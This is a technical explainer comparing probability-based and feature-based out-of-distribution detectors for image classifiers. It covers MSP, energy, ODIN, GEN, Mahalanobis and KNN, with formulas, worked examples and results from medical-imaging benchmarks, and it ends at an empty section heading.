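# Feature-based and probability-based out-of-distribution detectors, and when deep features work better on low-variance data

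## What an out-of-distribution detector does and what it can read

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector flags inputs unlike a classifier's training data. Image classifiers need one because they assign every input to one of the classes they learned. For a set of medical-imaging benchmarks in *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) trained a network to classify brain scans as healthy or Alzheimer's disease. All the training scans were T1-weighted MRI, one of the standard MRI settings. They then gave the network CT scans, which use X-rays and show the shrinkage of brain tissue, a sign that matters for this diagnosis, less clearly than MRI does. The network still labeled every CT scan "healthy" or "Alzheimer's" and gave a probability, but those probabilities were useless for telling the CT scans from ordinary MRI scans. Two detectors that used the network's internal activations told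 them apart without error.

Data from the same distribution as the training set are in-distribution (ID). All other data are out-of-distribution (OOD), whether they belong to a new class, are a new kind of image or were taken differently.

### From image to probability

A long stack of layers turns an image into a vector of $d$ numbers, $h$. These are the features, the activations in the network's penultimate layer. A final linear layer, the classifier head, then computes one raw score per class. With $C$ classes these scores, the logits, are

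$$\ell = Wh + b,$$

where $W$ is a matrix with one row of $d$ weights for each class and $b$ holds one constant per class. Last comes the softmax function, which turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{\ell_c}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{\ell_j}}.$$

The predicted class is the one with the largest probability.

Both of the last two steps lose information. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax output unchanged, so logits of (3, 0) and (13, 10) both give probabilities of about 95% and 5%. In a two-class network, the probabilities therefore depend only on the difference between the two logits. The head discards far more. ResNet-50, a widely used image network, has 2,048 features, and with two classes $W$ has only two rows. Any change in $h$ at right angles to both rows leaves both logits unchanged, and there are at least 2,046 independent directions like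 this. An image could be far from all the training images along one of them and still produce ordinary logits. Whether real OOD images do this is an empirical question, but if they do, a detector's performance might depend heavily on whether it uses features, logits or probabilities.

The simplest detector, maximum softmax probability (MSP), uses the network's final probabilities and treats a low top probability as a sign that the input may be out-of-distribution. The energy score uses the logits, one step earlier, and combines them into one number. The Mahalanobis and KNN scores use the still earlier features $h$. Mahalanobis measures the distance from an input's features to the nearest class mean, in units of the features' spread, while KNN measures the distance to the $k$-th nearest training feature.

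All four detectors are post-hoc, the only kind considered here. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the standard benchmark suite for natural images, describes post-hoc methods as scoring functions that are applied to a finished classifier and take effect only at inference. *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (Anthony and Kamnitsas, 2024) contrasts them with "ad-hoc" methods, which need a special architecture or training procedure, and with external methods, such as a separate network that tries to reconstruct the image. A post-hoc detector may still need the training images once, to compute class means or store a bank of features, but it leaves the classifier's weights, and therefore its accuracy, unchanged. Several detectors can also be compared on the same trained network, so that differences between them come from what they read and what they do with it, not from differences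 in training.

### Three families, with movable borders

Gutbrod and colleagues sort 24 post-hoc detectors by their source of information. Nine use mainly the logits or probabilities, six use only the features, and nine use both. The same three families serve here under slightly different names:

- A **probability-based** detector reads only logits or softmax probabilities.
- A **feature-based** detector scores an input by its position among the training features and does not use the logits.
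- A **hybrid** detector combines features with logits or probabilities.

The name "probability-based" is loose, because the family includes the energy score, which doesn't use probabilities. Other papers call the family confidence-based, classification-based or logit-based, and nobody seems to dispute that energy belongs in it.

Researchers disagree about how to classify ReAct and ViM. ReAct caps unusually large activations in $h$, passes the capped features through the head and computes the energy of the resulting logits. Gutbrod and colleagues call it a hybrid because it works on both the features and the logits. Anthony and Kamnitsas call it confidence-based because they ask only whether a method uses the output layer. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, also group it with the logit-based methods. ViM measures how much of the feature vector lies outside the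 main directions of the training features, converts that amount into an extra "virtual" logit and scores it together with the real ones. Gutbrod and colleagues call ViM a hybrid, Yang, Kar and colleagues call it distance-based, and Anthony and Kamnitsas's output-layer rule would make it confidence-based.

| Detector | What it reads | Gutbrod and colleagues | Anthony and Kamnitsas | Yang and colleagues | Family here |
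|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | probabilities | classification-based | confidence-based | logit- and softmax-based | probability-based |
| Energy | logits | classification-based | confidence-based | logit- and softmax-based | probability-based |
| ReAct | trimmed features, then logits | hybrid | confidence-based | logit- and softmax-based | hybrid |
| ViM | features and logits | hybrid | not tested | distance-based | hybrid |
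| Mahalanobis | features | feature-based | feature-based | distance-based | feature-based |
| KNN | features | feature-based | not tested | distance-based | feature-based |

Family averages are hard to compare across papers that group detectors differently, even though none of these groupings is wrong. A claim that "feature-based methods win" can include ViM's results in one paper but not in another. Comparisons between named detectors on the same network are safer.

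### Kinds of shift

Covariate shift is a change in how images look while the classes stay the same. To test for it in their brain-scan benchmark, Gutbrod and colleagues kept every scan from one scanner model, the Siemens Vision, out of the training data and used those scans for testing. They show the same sorts of patients and diagnoses as the training scans and differ only in the machine used.

Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag covariate-shifted images. Zhang and colleagues count them as in-distribution, arguing that a blurry photograph of a dog still shows a dog and the classifier should label it as one. Gutbrod and colleagues reply that in medicine the data for training such a robust classifier are often missing, so detecting the shift can be more useful than hoping to generalise across it. Anthony and Kamnitsas trained on skin photographs without rulers and treated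 photographs with a ruler as OOD, noting that some researchers would call this near-OOD. In this report, covariate-shifted images count as OOD, but some benchmarks reward a detector for flagging them and others penalise it.

Near-OOD data closely resemble the training data, while far-OOD data barely resemble them. For example, CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as airplane, bird and truck. In their benchmark, Zhang and colleagues classify photographs of other objects, such as apples and bottles, as near-OOD for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, and handwritten digits as far-OOD. They found no clean way to separate near from far by meaning for ImageNet, which has a thousand varied classes, so they sorted datasets by how well existing detectors performed on them. Near-OOD scores on ImageNet are therefore low partly because the datasets on which detectors performed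 worse were labeled near-OOD.

The CT scans show how much judgement goes into these labels. They come from subjects in the same study as the MRI scans, with the same two diagnoses, so strictly speaking they are a covariate shift. Gutbrod's team classed them as near-OOD because the images differ so much that nobody should expect a reliable classification. The team left T2-weighted MRI scans under covariate shift, although they also involve a change of imaging technique.

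A further distinction applies when all the training classes share one kind of image, such as stained tissue or satellite pictures, which *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) calls single-domain data. OOD inputs can then be in-domain, meaning unseen classes of the same kind of image, or out-of-domain, meaning a different kind of image. For a classifier trained on the classes "Residential" and "Industrial" from EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, forests and rivers seen from above are in-domain OOD, and handwritten digits are out-of-domain OOD. This distinction is not the same as the one between near-OOD and far-OOD. Yang and colleagues point out that for single-domain data, the usual near-OOD and far-OOD test sets are both out-of-domain, so neither tests for an unseen class within the domain. Medical near-OOD sets can mix in-domain and out-of-domain inputs. The brain-scan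 benchmark's near-OOD group includes CT, but also T1-weighted MRI scans of stroke patients, which are much closer to an unseen class within the same domain.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Every detector reduces an image to one number, its score. Zhang and colleagues write the decision as a rule: flag the image as OOD if the score is at least $\lambda$, the threshold, and accept it otherwise. A higher score means a more suspicious image. (Anthony and Kamnitsas use the opposite sign and flag whatever falls below the threshold, which changes nothing except the reading of their formulas.)

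Suppose a detector scores ten images, five ID and five OOD, as follows:

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | ID | ID | ID | ID | OOD | OOD | OOD | OOD | ID | OOD |

With a threshold of 7, the detector flags four images. Three are OOD and one is a false alarm. It misses the two OOD images with scores of 5 and 6. A lower threshold would catch those two and a higher one would remove the false alarm, but no threshold does both.

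AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures the quality of the ranking without fixing a threshold. It equals the chance that a random OOD image scores higher than a random ID image, with ties counted as half. The example has 5 × 5 = 25 such pairs. Four of the ID images score below all five OOD images, which makes 20 correctly ordered pairs. The ID image at 9 scores below only the OOD image at 10, which adds one more. The AUROC is therefore 21/25, or 84%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

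In the tests by Gutbrod and colleagues, the AUROC for separating CT from ordinary test scans was 47.94% for MSP and 41.02% for energy, against 100% for both Mahalanobis and KNN. Two other detectors, one that rescales the logits before the softmax and one that computes a kind of entropy from the probabilities, also scored exactly 47.94%. This is expected with two classes, because the scores from MSP and these two detectors depend only on the size of the gap between the two logits. They therefore put the images in the same order, and a more elaborate formula applied to the probabilities would not help.

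FPR@95 is the error rate on one group when the threshold handles 95% of the other group correctly. Papers differ on which group they hold at 95%, and this choice can change the result even for the same detector and scores. The example has only five images in each group, so 95% has to mean all five. Catching every OOD image requires lowering the threshold to 5, and the detector then wrongly flags one of the five ID images, which gives an FPR@95 of 20%. Accepting every ID image requires raising the threshold above 9, and the detector then misses four of the five OOD images, which gives an FPR@95 of 80%.

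Zhang and colleagues treat OOD images as the positive class, so they fix the share of OOD images caught and count errors on ID images. Yang and colleagues do the same in their 2026 paper. They computed Mahalanobis scores from the features of DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, without further training on the task. Averaged over eight single-domain datasets, FPR@95 was 1.09% for out-of-domain images and 81.21% for in-domain ones, so catching 95% of the in-domain images from unseen classes would mean rejecting about four in five ID images.

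The text of *OpenMIBOOD* gives the reverse definition, with 95% of the ID data handled correctly. But Gutbrod and colleagues evidently counted errors on ID images as well, because the error rates for the individual brain-scan test sets are all whole multiples of 1/181, and there are 181 ID test scans. The reverse definition is practical for a hospital that installs a detector. The hospital has plenty of ID images but no representative sample of whatever will go wrong, so it can only set the threshold from ID images. Yang and colleagues (2025) set a filter's threshold this way, choosing the value that lets 99% of the training images pass.

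A detector with an AUROC well below 50% does worse than guessing because it ranks the images backwards. In the brain-scan benchmark, MSP had an AUROC of 19.36% on T2-weighted MRI scans. In about four out of five pairs, the network gave the unfamiliar T2-weighted scan a higher top probability than the ordinary one. Gutbrod and colleagues traced a similar reversal in a classifier of surgical instruments. Its "Grasper" predictions had a mean probability of 79.07% on ID images and 94.04% on images of robotic instruments from a different operation. The features of the robotic-instrument images lay mostly near the Grasper cluster, so the head assigned them to that class with high confidence.

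Reversing such a detector's score to get the 80.64% AUROC works only if one knows in advance which shift to expect. On MRI scans of the heart and the abdomen, the same MSP score on the same brain-scan network had AUROCs of 77.18% and 79.71%, which reversing the score would have lowered to 22.82% and 20.29%.

Gutbrod's team suggested that feature-based detectors did well on their medical images because such datasets have few classes and vary little, which may keep the features of each class close together. Do few classes and low variance favour feature-based detectors, and if so, what inside the network causes the advantage?

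## Computing a score from logits and probabilities

Probability-based detectors assume that a classifier is less confident on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. They differ in how they measure confidence. A higher score again means that an image is more likely to be out-of-distribution, so several formulas below have a minus sign that the original papers leave out.

### Maximum softmax probability

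The oldest score in the family is MSP, which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, offered as a baseline for later detectors to beat:

$$S_{\text{MSP}} = -\max_c p_c.$$

They did not trust the probability itself, because a classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise a mean top probability of 91%. Real digits usually got even higher top probabilities, however, so the AUROC for separating noise from digits was 90%. A detector only has to score in-distribution images above out-of-distribution ones, so even badly inflated probabilities can be useful.

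In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, when the logits of a two-class network differ by more than about 17, the top probability rounds to exactly 1. Images with very different logit gaps then get the same score. Computing the log probability directly from the logits avoids this.

### Maximum logit and energy

Suppose a three-class network produces the logits (4, 1, 0) for one image and (2, −1, −2) for another. Each logit of the second image is 2 lower than the corresponding logit of the first. Subtracting the same number from every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities, so both images have an MSP of about 0.936, and any score computed only from the probabilities is the same for both.

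The maximum logit score skips the softmax:

$$S_{\text{max logit}} = -\max_c \ell_c.$$

It gives −4 and −2, so the second image is more suspicious. The energy score, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed, combines all the logits:

$$S_{\text{energy}} = -\log \sum_{c=1}^{C} e^{\ell_c}.$$

The log-sum-exp values are about 4.07 and 2.07, so the energies are −4.07 and −2.07. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula shows how the three scores are related:

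$$S_{\text{energy}} = -\max_c \ell_c + \log \max_c p_c.$$

Energy is the maximum logit score minus the logarithm of the MSP. That logarithm lies between $-\log C$ and 0, and it is close to 0 when the classifier is confident. Energy and maximum logit therefore rank confident predictions almost identically.

Both scores help if familiar images tend to produce larger logits. Liu, Owens and colleagues compare a CIFAR-10 photograph with a house number from SVHN, a set of street-view digits. The top probabilities were 1.0 and 0.99, but the energies were −11.19 and −7.11. They also set thresholds that accepted 95% of ID images and measured the share of OOD images that were also accepted. Averaged over six OOD datasets, switching from MSP to energy cut this share from 51.04% to 33.01%. The AUROC rose much less, from 90.90% to 91.88%, and it fell on two of the six datasets. On SVHN, it fell from 91.89%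 to 90.96%, so the example pair makes energy look better than it was on that dataset as a whole.

They also argue that energy tracks the probability density of the training data, with low energy where training images are common. Training does not guarantee this. The standard loss for an image of class $y$ is $-\log p_y$, which depends only on the probabilities. Adding the same number to all of an image's logits changes its energy but not its probabilities, so two networks can have the same loss and the same predictions on every image while their energies differ by arbitrary amounts. Training raises the logit of the correct class, which usually lowers the energy of training images, but the loss does not require higher energy on other images. *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-Distribution Detection* also concludes that earlier scores can be suboptimal. Its alternative has a provable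 link to likelihood, but only under the assumption that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution.

### Temperature scaling and ODIN

Temperature scaling divides every logit by a number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_c(T) = \frac{e^{\ell_c/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{\ell_j/T}}.$$

A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities. With two classes this never changes the order of the images, but with three or more it can. Suppose the classes are dog, cat and truck, and the logits are (8, 6, 0) for image A and (6, 3, 3) for image B. At $T=1$ the MSP is 0.881 for A and 0.909 for B, so A is more suspicious. At $T=10$ the values are 0.441 and 0.403, and B is more suspicious. At low temperature the nearest rival matters most, and A has a close one. At high temperature all rivals count about equally, because

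$$\max_c p_c(T) \approx \frac{1}{C}\left(1 + \frac{1}{CT}\sum_{j}\left(\max_c \ell_c - \ell_j\right)\right).$$

The ranking then depends on the average lead of the top logit over the others, which is larger for A.

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, observed this pattern in real outputs. For a CIFAR-10 image of a dog, the network's cat logit was close behind the dog logit, while the car and truck logits were far lower. For an OOD image, one logit was high and the rest were close together. Their detector, ODIN, therefore uses a high temperature, often 1,000. According to *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), the temperature works by moving the score from probabilities back to logits, and this insight led to the maximum logit score. The two scores still differ, because adding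 a constant to every logit changes the maximum logit but not its average lead over the others.

ODIN also alters the image slightly before scoring it. It computes the gradient of the log top probability with respect to each pixel and moves every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that makes the network more confident:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x \log \max_c p_c(x;T)\right), \qquad S_{\text{ODIN}} = -\max_c p_c(\tilde{x};T).$$

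For small $\varepsilon$, the log of the top probability rises by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute gradients. Liang and colleagues found that these gradients tend to be larger on ID images, so confidence rises more on ID images than on OOD images, which separates the two groups' scores. The method requires a backward pass through the whole network, which a user who sees only the outputs cannot run.

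With a network trained on CIFAR-10 and thresholds that accepted 95% of ID images, ODIN reduced the share of accepted OOD images from 34.7% to 4.3% on crops from TinyImageNet, a collection of small everyday photographs. It helped far less when the OOD images were of the same kind as the training images but came from unseen classes. When Liang and colleagues trained on 80 of the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and tested on the other 20, the share fell only from 84.1% to 81.1%.

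They also chose $T$ and $\varepsilon$ separately for each OOD dataset, using 1,000 images from that dataset. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measured the effect of this practice on another detector, which has one adjustable constant. When they tuned the constant on the dataset used for testing, AUROC was higher than on a new dataset, by 0.52 points for ImageNet and 1.53 points for CIFAR-100.

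The energy score can also use a temperature, but Liu, Owens and colleagues found that raising it above 1 made detection worse. At very high temperatures, the score ranks images by their average logit, so the largest logit counts no more than the others.

### Generalized entropy

Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. Liu, Lochman and Zach (2023), in *GEN*, designed a version for users who can see only a network's probabilities, as with many commercial classifiers. GEN sorts the probabilities from largest to smallest and sums over the top $M$:

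$$S_{\text{GEN}} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} p_{(m)}^{\gamma}\left(1-p_{(m)}\right)^{\gamma}, \qquad 0<\gamma<1.$$

DEEL's *Generalized Entropy*, a software tutorial, gives $\gamma = 0.1$ as the original recommendation. This small exponent makes the score very sensitive to small drops in confidence. In a two-class network, when the top probability falls from 100% to 99%, GEN rises from zero to 72% of its maximum, while Shannon entropy rises to only 8% of its maximum.

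Unlike MSP, GEN also depends on how the remaining probability is spread across the other classes. Suppose two images both have a top probability of 0.9. If the other 0.1 all belongs to one class, the GEN score is about 1.57. If ten classes share it equally, the score is about 7.09. The cut-off at $M$ is necessary because even a class with a probability of one in a million adds about 0.25. Without it, hundreds of negligible classes in a thousand-class network could outweigh the few likely ones.

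*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) lists several other entropy scores, including Shannon and Rényi entropy. Since they all start from the probabilities, none can separate the two images in the first example:

| Detector | Logits (4, 1, 0) | Logits (2, −1, −2) |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | −0.936 | −0.936 |
| MSP with $T=10$ | −0.415 | −0.415 |
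| GEN with $\gamma=0.1$, all classes | 2.15 | 2.15 |
| Maximum logit | −4 | −2 |
| Energy | −4.07 | −2.07 |

### When unfamiliar images make the classifier more sure

Liu, Lochman and Zach justify GEN by pointing out that standard losses reward a classifier for putting all its probability on one class, so test images close to the training data should get confident predictions. This reasoning doesn't extend to unfamiliar images, because the loss has no term for them and training therefore doesn't require the classifier to give them low-confidence predictions.

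Detection performance can then depend on the random seed. *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) reports that, for CIFAR-10 networks with standard training, entropy detected house numbers with an average AUROC of 88.40% and a standard deviation of 3.43 points across seeds. With some seeds, the network was highly confident about digits that resemble none of its classes.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that for a common type of network, confidence can even grow with distance. A ReLU is a unit that replaces negative values with zero. A network of ReLUs and linear layers divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of convex regions, and within each region the logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant, $\ell = Vx + a$. If one multiplies an input $x$ by an ever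 larger factor $\alpha$, it eventually enters one region and stays there. From then on, the lead of class $k$ over class $j$ is

$$\ell_k - \ell_j = \alpha\,(v_k - v_j)\cdot x + a_k - a_j,$$

where $v_k$ and $v_j$ are rows of $V$. For almost every starting point one class has the steepest slope, so its lead grows without limit and its probability approaches 100%. Dividing the logits by a temperature only delays this.

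The proof has three conditions:

- The network must be piecewise linear in this sense. Convolutions, residual connections and the usual pooling layers qualify, but the attention layers of vision transformers do not.
- No two rows of $V$ may be identical in the region where the input ends up. Hein and colleagues consider a violation hardly imaginable in a normally trained network.
- The input must be able to grow without limit. Pixel values cannot, so the theorem does not directly apply to images.

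Hein and colleagues tested how much the last condition matters. They multiplied random noise images by growing factors until a CIFAR-10 network was 99.9% confident, which took a median factor of 8.1. After they moved the pixels back into the valid range, the network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the images. But these images were built to cause overconfidence. On their ordinary noise images, the mean top probability was 82.5%, compared with 94.9% on CIFAR-10 test images.

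The theorem is about probabilities and doesn't determine how the energy score behaves. If the largest slope is positive, the top logit grows and an energy detector scores the image as increasingly in-distribution. If it is negative, energy rises and the detector eventually flags the image as out-of-distribution.

Changing the network can prevent overconfidence far from the training data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) describes an extra class that dominates there. Hein and colleagues instead trained their CIFAR-10 network to give low-confidence predictions on noise, which raised the AUROC of MSP on house numbers from 85.0% to 97.8%. On CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much more like the training data, the AUROC fell slightly, from 85.6% to 85.0%, so overconfidence on images that resemble the training data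 seems to be a separate problem.

### The Grasper case

The surgical-instrument classifier of Gutbrod and colleagues shows this second kind of overconfidence on ordinary images. It was more confident in its "Grasper" predictions on images of robotic instruments than on ID images. Its data came from videos of gallbladder removals and had seven classes: six instruments and "No-Instrument". The images of robotic instruments came from the EndoSeg18 dataset and showed kidney operations on pigs.

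Gutbrod and colleagues found these images near the Grasper cluster in a two-dimensional map of the features, and they suspect that the classifier tends to label any instrument "Grasper" if it does not clearly belong to another class. Such maps can distort distances, but the explanation fits how a linear head computes logits, which depend on how far the features extend in each class's direction. An unfamiliar instrument whose features extend further in the Grasper direction than those of real graspers will get a larger Grasper logit.

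The nine probability-based detectors had an average AUROC of 33.71% on EndoSeg18:

| Detector | What makes an image suspicious | AUROC on EndoSeg18 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | small logits | 14.38% |
| Maximum logit | small top logit | 14.39% |
| ODIN | low top probability after temperature and pixel changes | 18.59% |
| Temperature scaling | low top probability after rescaling | 31.49% |
| Dropout | low top probability after randomly deleting features | 34.60% |
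| MSP | low top probability | 34.61% |
| GEN | spread-out probabilities | 37.40% |
| KL matching | probabilities unlike the average pattern of any class | 53.45% |
| OpenMax | logits far from the class averages | 64.51% |

Energy did much worse than MSP because it also depends on the overall size of the logits, which here were larger for the unfamiliar images. KL matching and OpenMax, the only two methods above 50%, compare an output with what is typical for a class. They probably did better because they can also treat an unusually confident output as abnormal.

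A confident prediction on an OOD image is sometimes correct. Gutbrod and colleagues also tested the network on Kvasir-SEG, a set of 1,000 bowel polyp images, and found that its "No-Instrument" predictions had higher scores there than on ID data. The AUROC of MSP was 28.45%. Only ten of the images contain an instrument, so "No-Instrument" is usually the right answer.

### Noticing the failure, and why calibration does not cure it

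With some known OOD images, a user can detect the failure from an AUROC below 50%, or from a histogram of top probabilities in which the OOD images lie to the right of the ID images instead of to the left. It is best to check each OOD source separately. On the three near-OOD datasets for the surgical network, MSP had AUROCs of 61.67%, 54.20% and 34.61%. Their average, 50.16%, looks like random guessing and hides the reversal on EndoSeg18. Separate histograms for each predicted class can also reveal a problem like the one with "Grasper".

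The failure is easy to miss without known OOD images, because a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images will still do so, even though it may accept a larger share of OOD images. If confidence rises after a hospital installs a new device, or one class suddenly becomes much more common, someone should check the images before treating the higher confidence as an improvement.

Calibrating a classifier on ID images does not guarantee that it will be less confident on OOD images. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of its predictions with 80% confidence are correct. The usual method is to choose the temperature that best fits a set of labeled ID images. A classifier can therefore be perfectly calibrated on images of gallbladder operations and still be 94% confident about robotic instruments. Temperature scaling also divides the logits of every image by the same number. With two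 classes, this leaves the AUROC of MSP unchanged. Liu, Lochman and Zach expect the same result in general, but with more classes the AUROC can change. In the seven-class surgical network, recalibration lowered the AUROC on EndoSeg18 from 34.61% to 31.49%.

On the same images, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 94.81%, while KNN had 40.92%. The features therefore contained enough information to detect the robotic instruments, but the result depended on how the detector measured distance.

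## Computing a score from deep features

Feature-based detectors differ mainly in how they measure the distance from a new image's features to those of the training images. As before, a higher score means the image is more likely to be out-of-distribution.

### The Mahalanobis score

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) introduced the Mahalanobis score for neural networks. Anyone who has the trained network and its training images can compute it in five steps:

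1. Run every training image through the network and save its features $h_i$ and its class $y_i$.
2. Average the features of each class to get the class means $\mu_c$.
3. Subtract from each feature vector the mean of its own class, and compute one shared covariance matrix $\Sigma$ from all $N$ differences.
4. Invert $\Sigma$.
5. For a new image with features $h$, compute the squared distance to every class mean and keep the smallest.

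In symbols,

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(h_i-\mu_{y_i})(h_i-\mu_{y_i})^{\top}, \qquad d_c(h) = (h-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c), \qquad S_{\text{Maha}} = \min_c d_c(h).$$

The first four steps happen only once and need no OOD images, and there is no constant to tune. The original version also combined distances from several layers and altered the pixels slightly before scoring, much as ODIN does, but most later papers use only features from the penultimate layer.

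The formula comes from a model in which the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution and all classes share the same covariance. The squared distance to a class mean is then, up to a constant, minus twice the logarithm of that class's probability density. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, show that under this model the correct class probabilities are a softmax of linear functions of $h$, with weights $\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$. A classifier head has the same form, but it can classify well even if the features are not Gaussian, so good classification does not imply that the model holds.

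### A two-dimensional example

Suppose a network has two features and two classes, with class means (3, 0) and (−3, 0). Within each class, the variance is 1 along the first coordinate and 0.04 along the second, so $\Sigma = \operatorname{diag}(1, 0.04)$. The head uses only the first coordinate and computes the logits $3h_1$ and $-3h_1$.

An image with features (3, 1) has logits of 9 and −9, so its top probability is above 99.99999% and MSP treats it as a perfectly ordinary image. But its squared distance to the nearest class mean is

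$$\frac{(3-3)^2}{1} + \frac{(1-0)^2}{0.04} = 25.$$

In a two-dimensional Gaussian, 99% of points lie within a squared Mahalanobis distance of 9.21 from the mean, so the score easily flags this image.

An image with features (0, 0) has two equal logits, so its top probability is 50%, the lowest possible with two classes. The MSP threshold that accepts 99% of ID images is about 98.3%, so MSP flags this image as OOD. Its squared distance to each class mean is 9, just below the distance at which the Mahalanobis score would flag it.

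Euclidean distance would also miss (3, 1), because that point is 1 away from the class mean, the same distance as (4, 0), which is a typical member of the class. The point (3, 1) stands out only after dividing by the variance.

### Why low-variance directions matter

The same division happens in any number of dimensions. Let $\lambda_j$ be the variance of the features along the $j$-th eigenvector of $\Sigma$, and $a_j$ the distance between $h$ and $\mu_c$ along it. Then

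$$d_c(h) = \sum_{j=1}^{d}\frac{a_j^2}{\lambda_j}.$$

A small step in a direction where the training features hardly vary can therefore affect the score more than a large step in a direction where they vary a lot.

Kamoi and Kobayashi tested how much of the signal comes from these low-variance directions. They trained a ResNet with 512 features on CIFAR-10 and used SVHN house numbers as OOD images. They sorted the directions by variance and separated the first nine, which explained about 70% of the variance, from the rest.

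| Directions used | Accuracy of a linear classifier | AUROC of the Mahalanobis score |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 94.1% | 93.92% |
| First 9 | 94.1% | 88.09% |
| Other 503 | 20.5% | 94.05% |

The 503 low-variance directions were nearly useless for telling the ten classes apart (guessing would give 10% accuracy), but they detected house numbers as well as the full set did. For the classifier, Kamoi and Kobayashi computed the directions without first subtracting the class means. Using those 503 directions for detection gave almost the same AUROC, 93.94%. Nine directions may have been enough to classify because ten class means differ from their overall mean in at most nine dimensions, though Kamoi and Kobayashi call the split after nine arbitrary.

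They also dropped the class labels and measured the distance to a single overall mean with a single overall covariance. The AUROC was 93.92%, the same as with class means. So on this task, the Mahalanobis score worked because house numbers moved the features in directions that the classifier hardly uses, not because the score recognised the classes. This is plausibly because training determines how training images behave along these directions but doesn't constrain other images.

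Other kinds of OOD data can show the opposite pattern. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) trained a network on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, so both sets were small photographs of everyday objects. The OOD images had clearly larger distances than the ID images only along the 120 directions with the highest variance. Distances were similar along the other directions, which contributed much of the total. The AUROC was 74.98%.

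Uninformative directions make detection harder by adding noise to the distance. If the features are Gaussian, each uninformative direction adds 1 to the squared distance on average, with a variance of 2. Five hundred of them add an average of 500, with a standard deviation of about 32. An unfamiliar image whose squared distance is 20 higher along the informative directions can easily go undetected because that variation is larger.

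A direction has low variance if a given network's features barely spread along it, whereas a dataset has low variance if its images look alike. CIFAR-10 contains airplanes, frogs and trucks, yet the network trained on it still had hundreds of low-variance directions. Kamoi and Kobayashi's result therefore explains why the Mahalanobis score can work at all, but it is no evidence that the score works better on uniform images. Smaller variance alone would not help either, because if the features of all images, ID and OOD, shrank by the same factor, every Mahalanobis distance would stay the same.

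### Relative Mahalanobis

Ren and colleagues responded to the noise problem by subtracting a second distance. They fitted one more Gaussian to all the training features without regard to class, with mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$, and defined

$$S_{\text{RMaha}} = \min_c d_c(h) - d_0(h), \qquad d_0(h) = (h-\mu_0)^{\top}\Sigma_0^{-1}(h-\mu_0).$$

The two Gaussians are nearly identical along any direction in which all classes have the same mean, so the two terms cancel there. The remaining score comes from directions that separate the classes. This method raised the AUROC from 74.98% to 81.08% on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10.

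The subtraction can also remove a useful signal. In the two-dimensional example, the overall mean is (0, 0) and the overall covariance is $\operatorname{diag}(10, 0.04)$, because the gap between the classes adds 9 to the variance of the first coordinate. The second coordinate of the image at (3, 1) adds 25 to both distances, so it cancels out of the score. Relative Mahalanobis is therefore a poor choice for a shift like the one from CIFAR-10 to house numbers, where the signal was in the directions that the subtraction cancels. Anthony and Kamnitsas found it worse than the plain score on both of their medical tasks, where the OOD images contained rulers or written annotations.

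### KNN

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, avoided class means and covariances altogether. Their detector first divides every feature vector by its length, $z = h/\lVert h\rVert$, and stores the results for the training images. For a new image it sorts the stored vectors by their distance to $z$ and returns the distance to the $k$-th nearest:

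$$S_{\text{KNN}} = \lVert z - z_{(k)}\rVert.$$

The score is a rough measure of local density, since the $k$-th neighbor is close where training images are common. It does not assume that clusters have any particular shape. Sun and colleagues used $k=50$ for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet.

Dividing each feature vector by its length was essential. In one of the ImageNet networks tested, ID features were longer than OOD features, so even two ID vectors could be far apart. Without this normalization, the share of OOD images accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images was 61 percentage points higher.

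The main resource requirement is storage. With 1,000 images per class and 2,048 features per image, ImageNet requires storing about two billion numbers. A random 1% of the images worked about as well when $k$ was lowered to 10. The AUROC was 84.59%, compared with 84.37% for the full set.

Unlike the Mahalanobis score, KNN does not adjust for the spread along each direction. Two ID vectors in many dimensions are already some distance apart, mostly because of the high-variance directions, so a small step along a low-variance direction barely changes that distance. This could be why KNN missed the robotic instruments that the Mahalanobis score caught, although KNN also discards the length of the features, which may have contributed.

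### Residual and ViM

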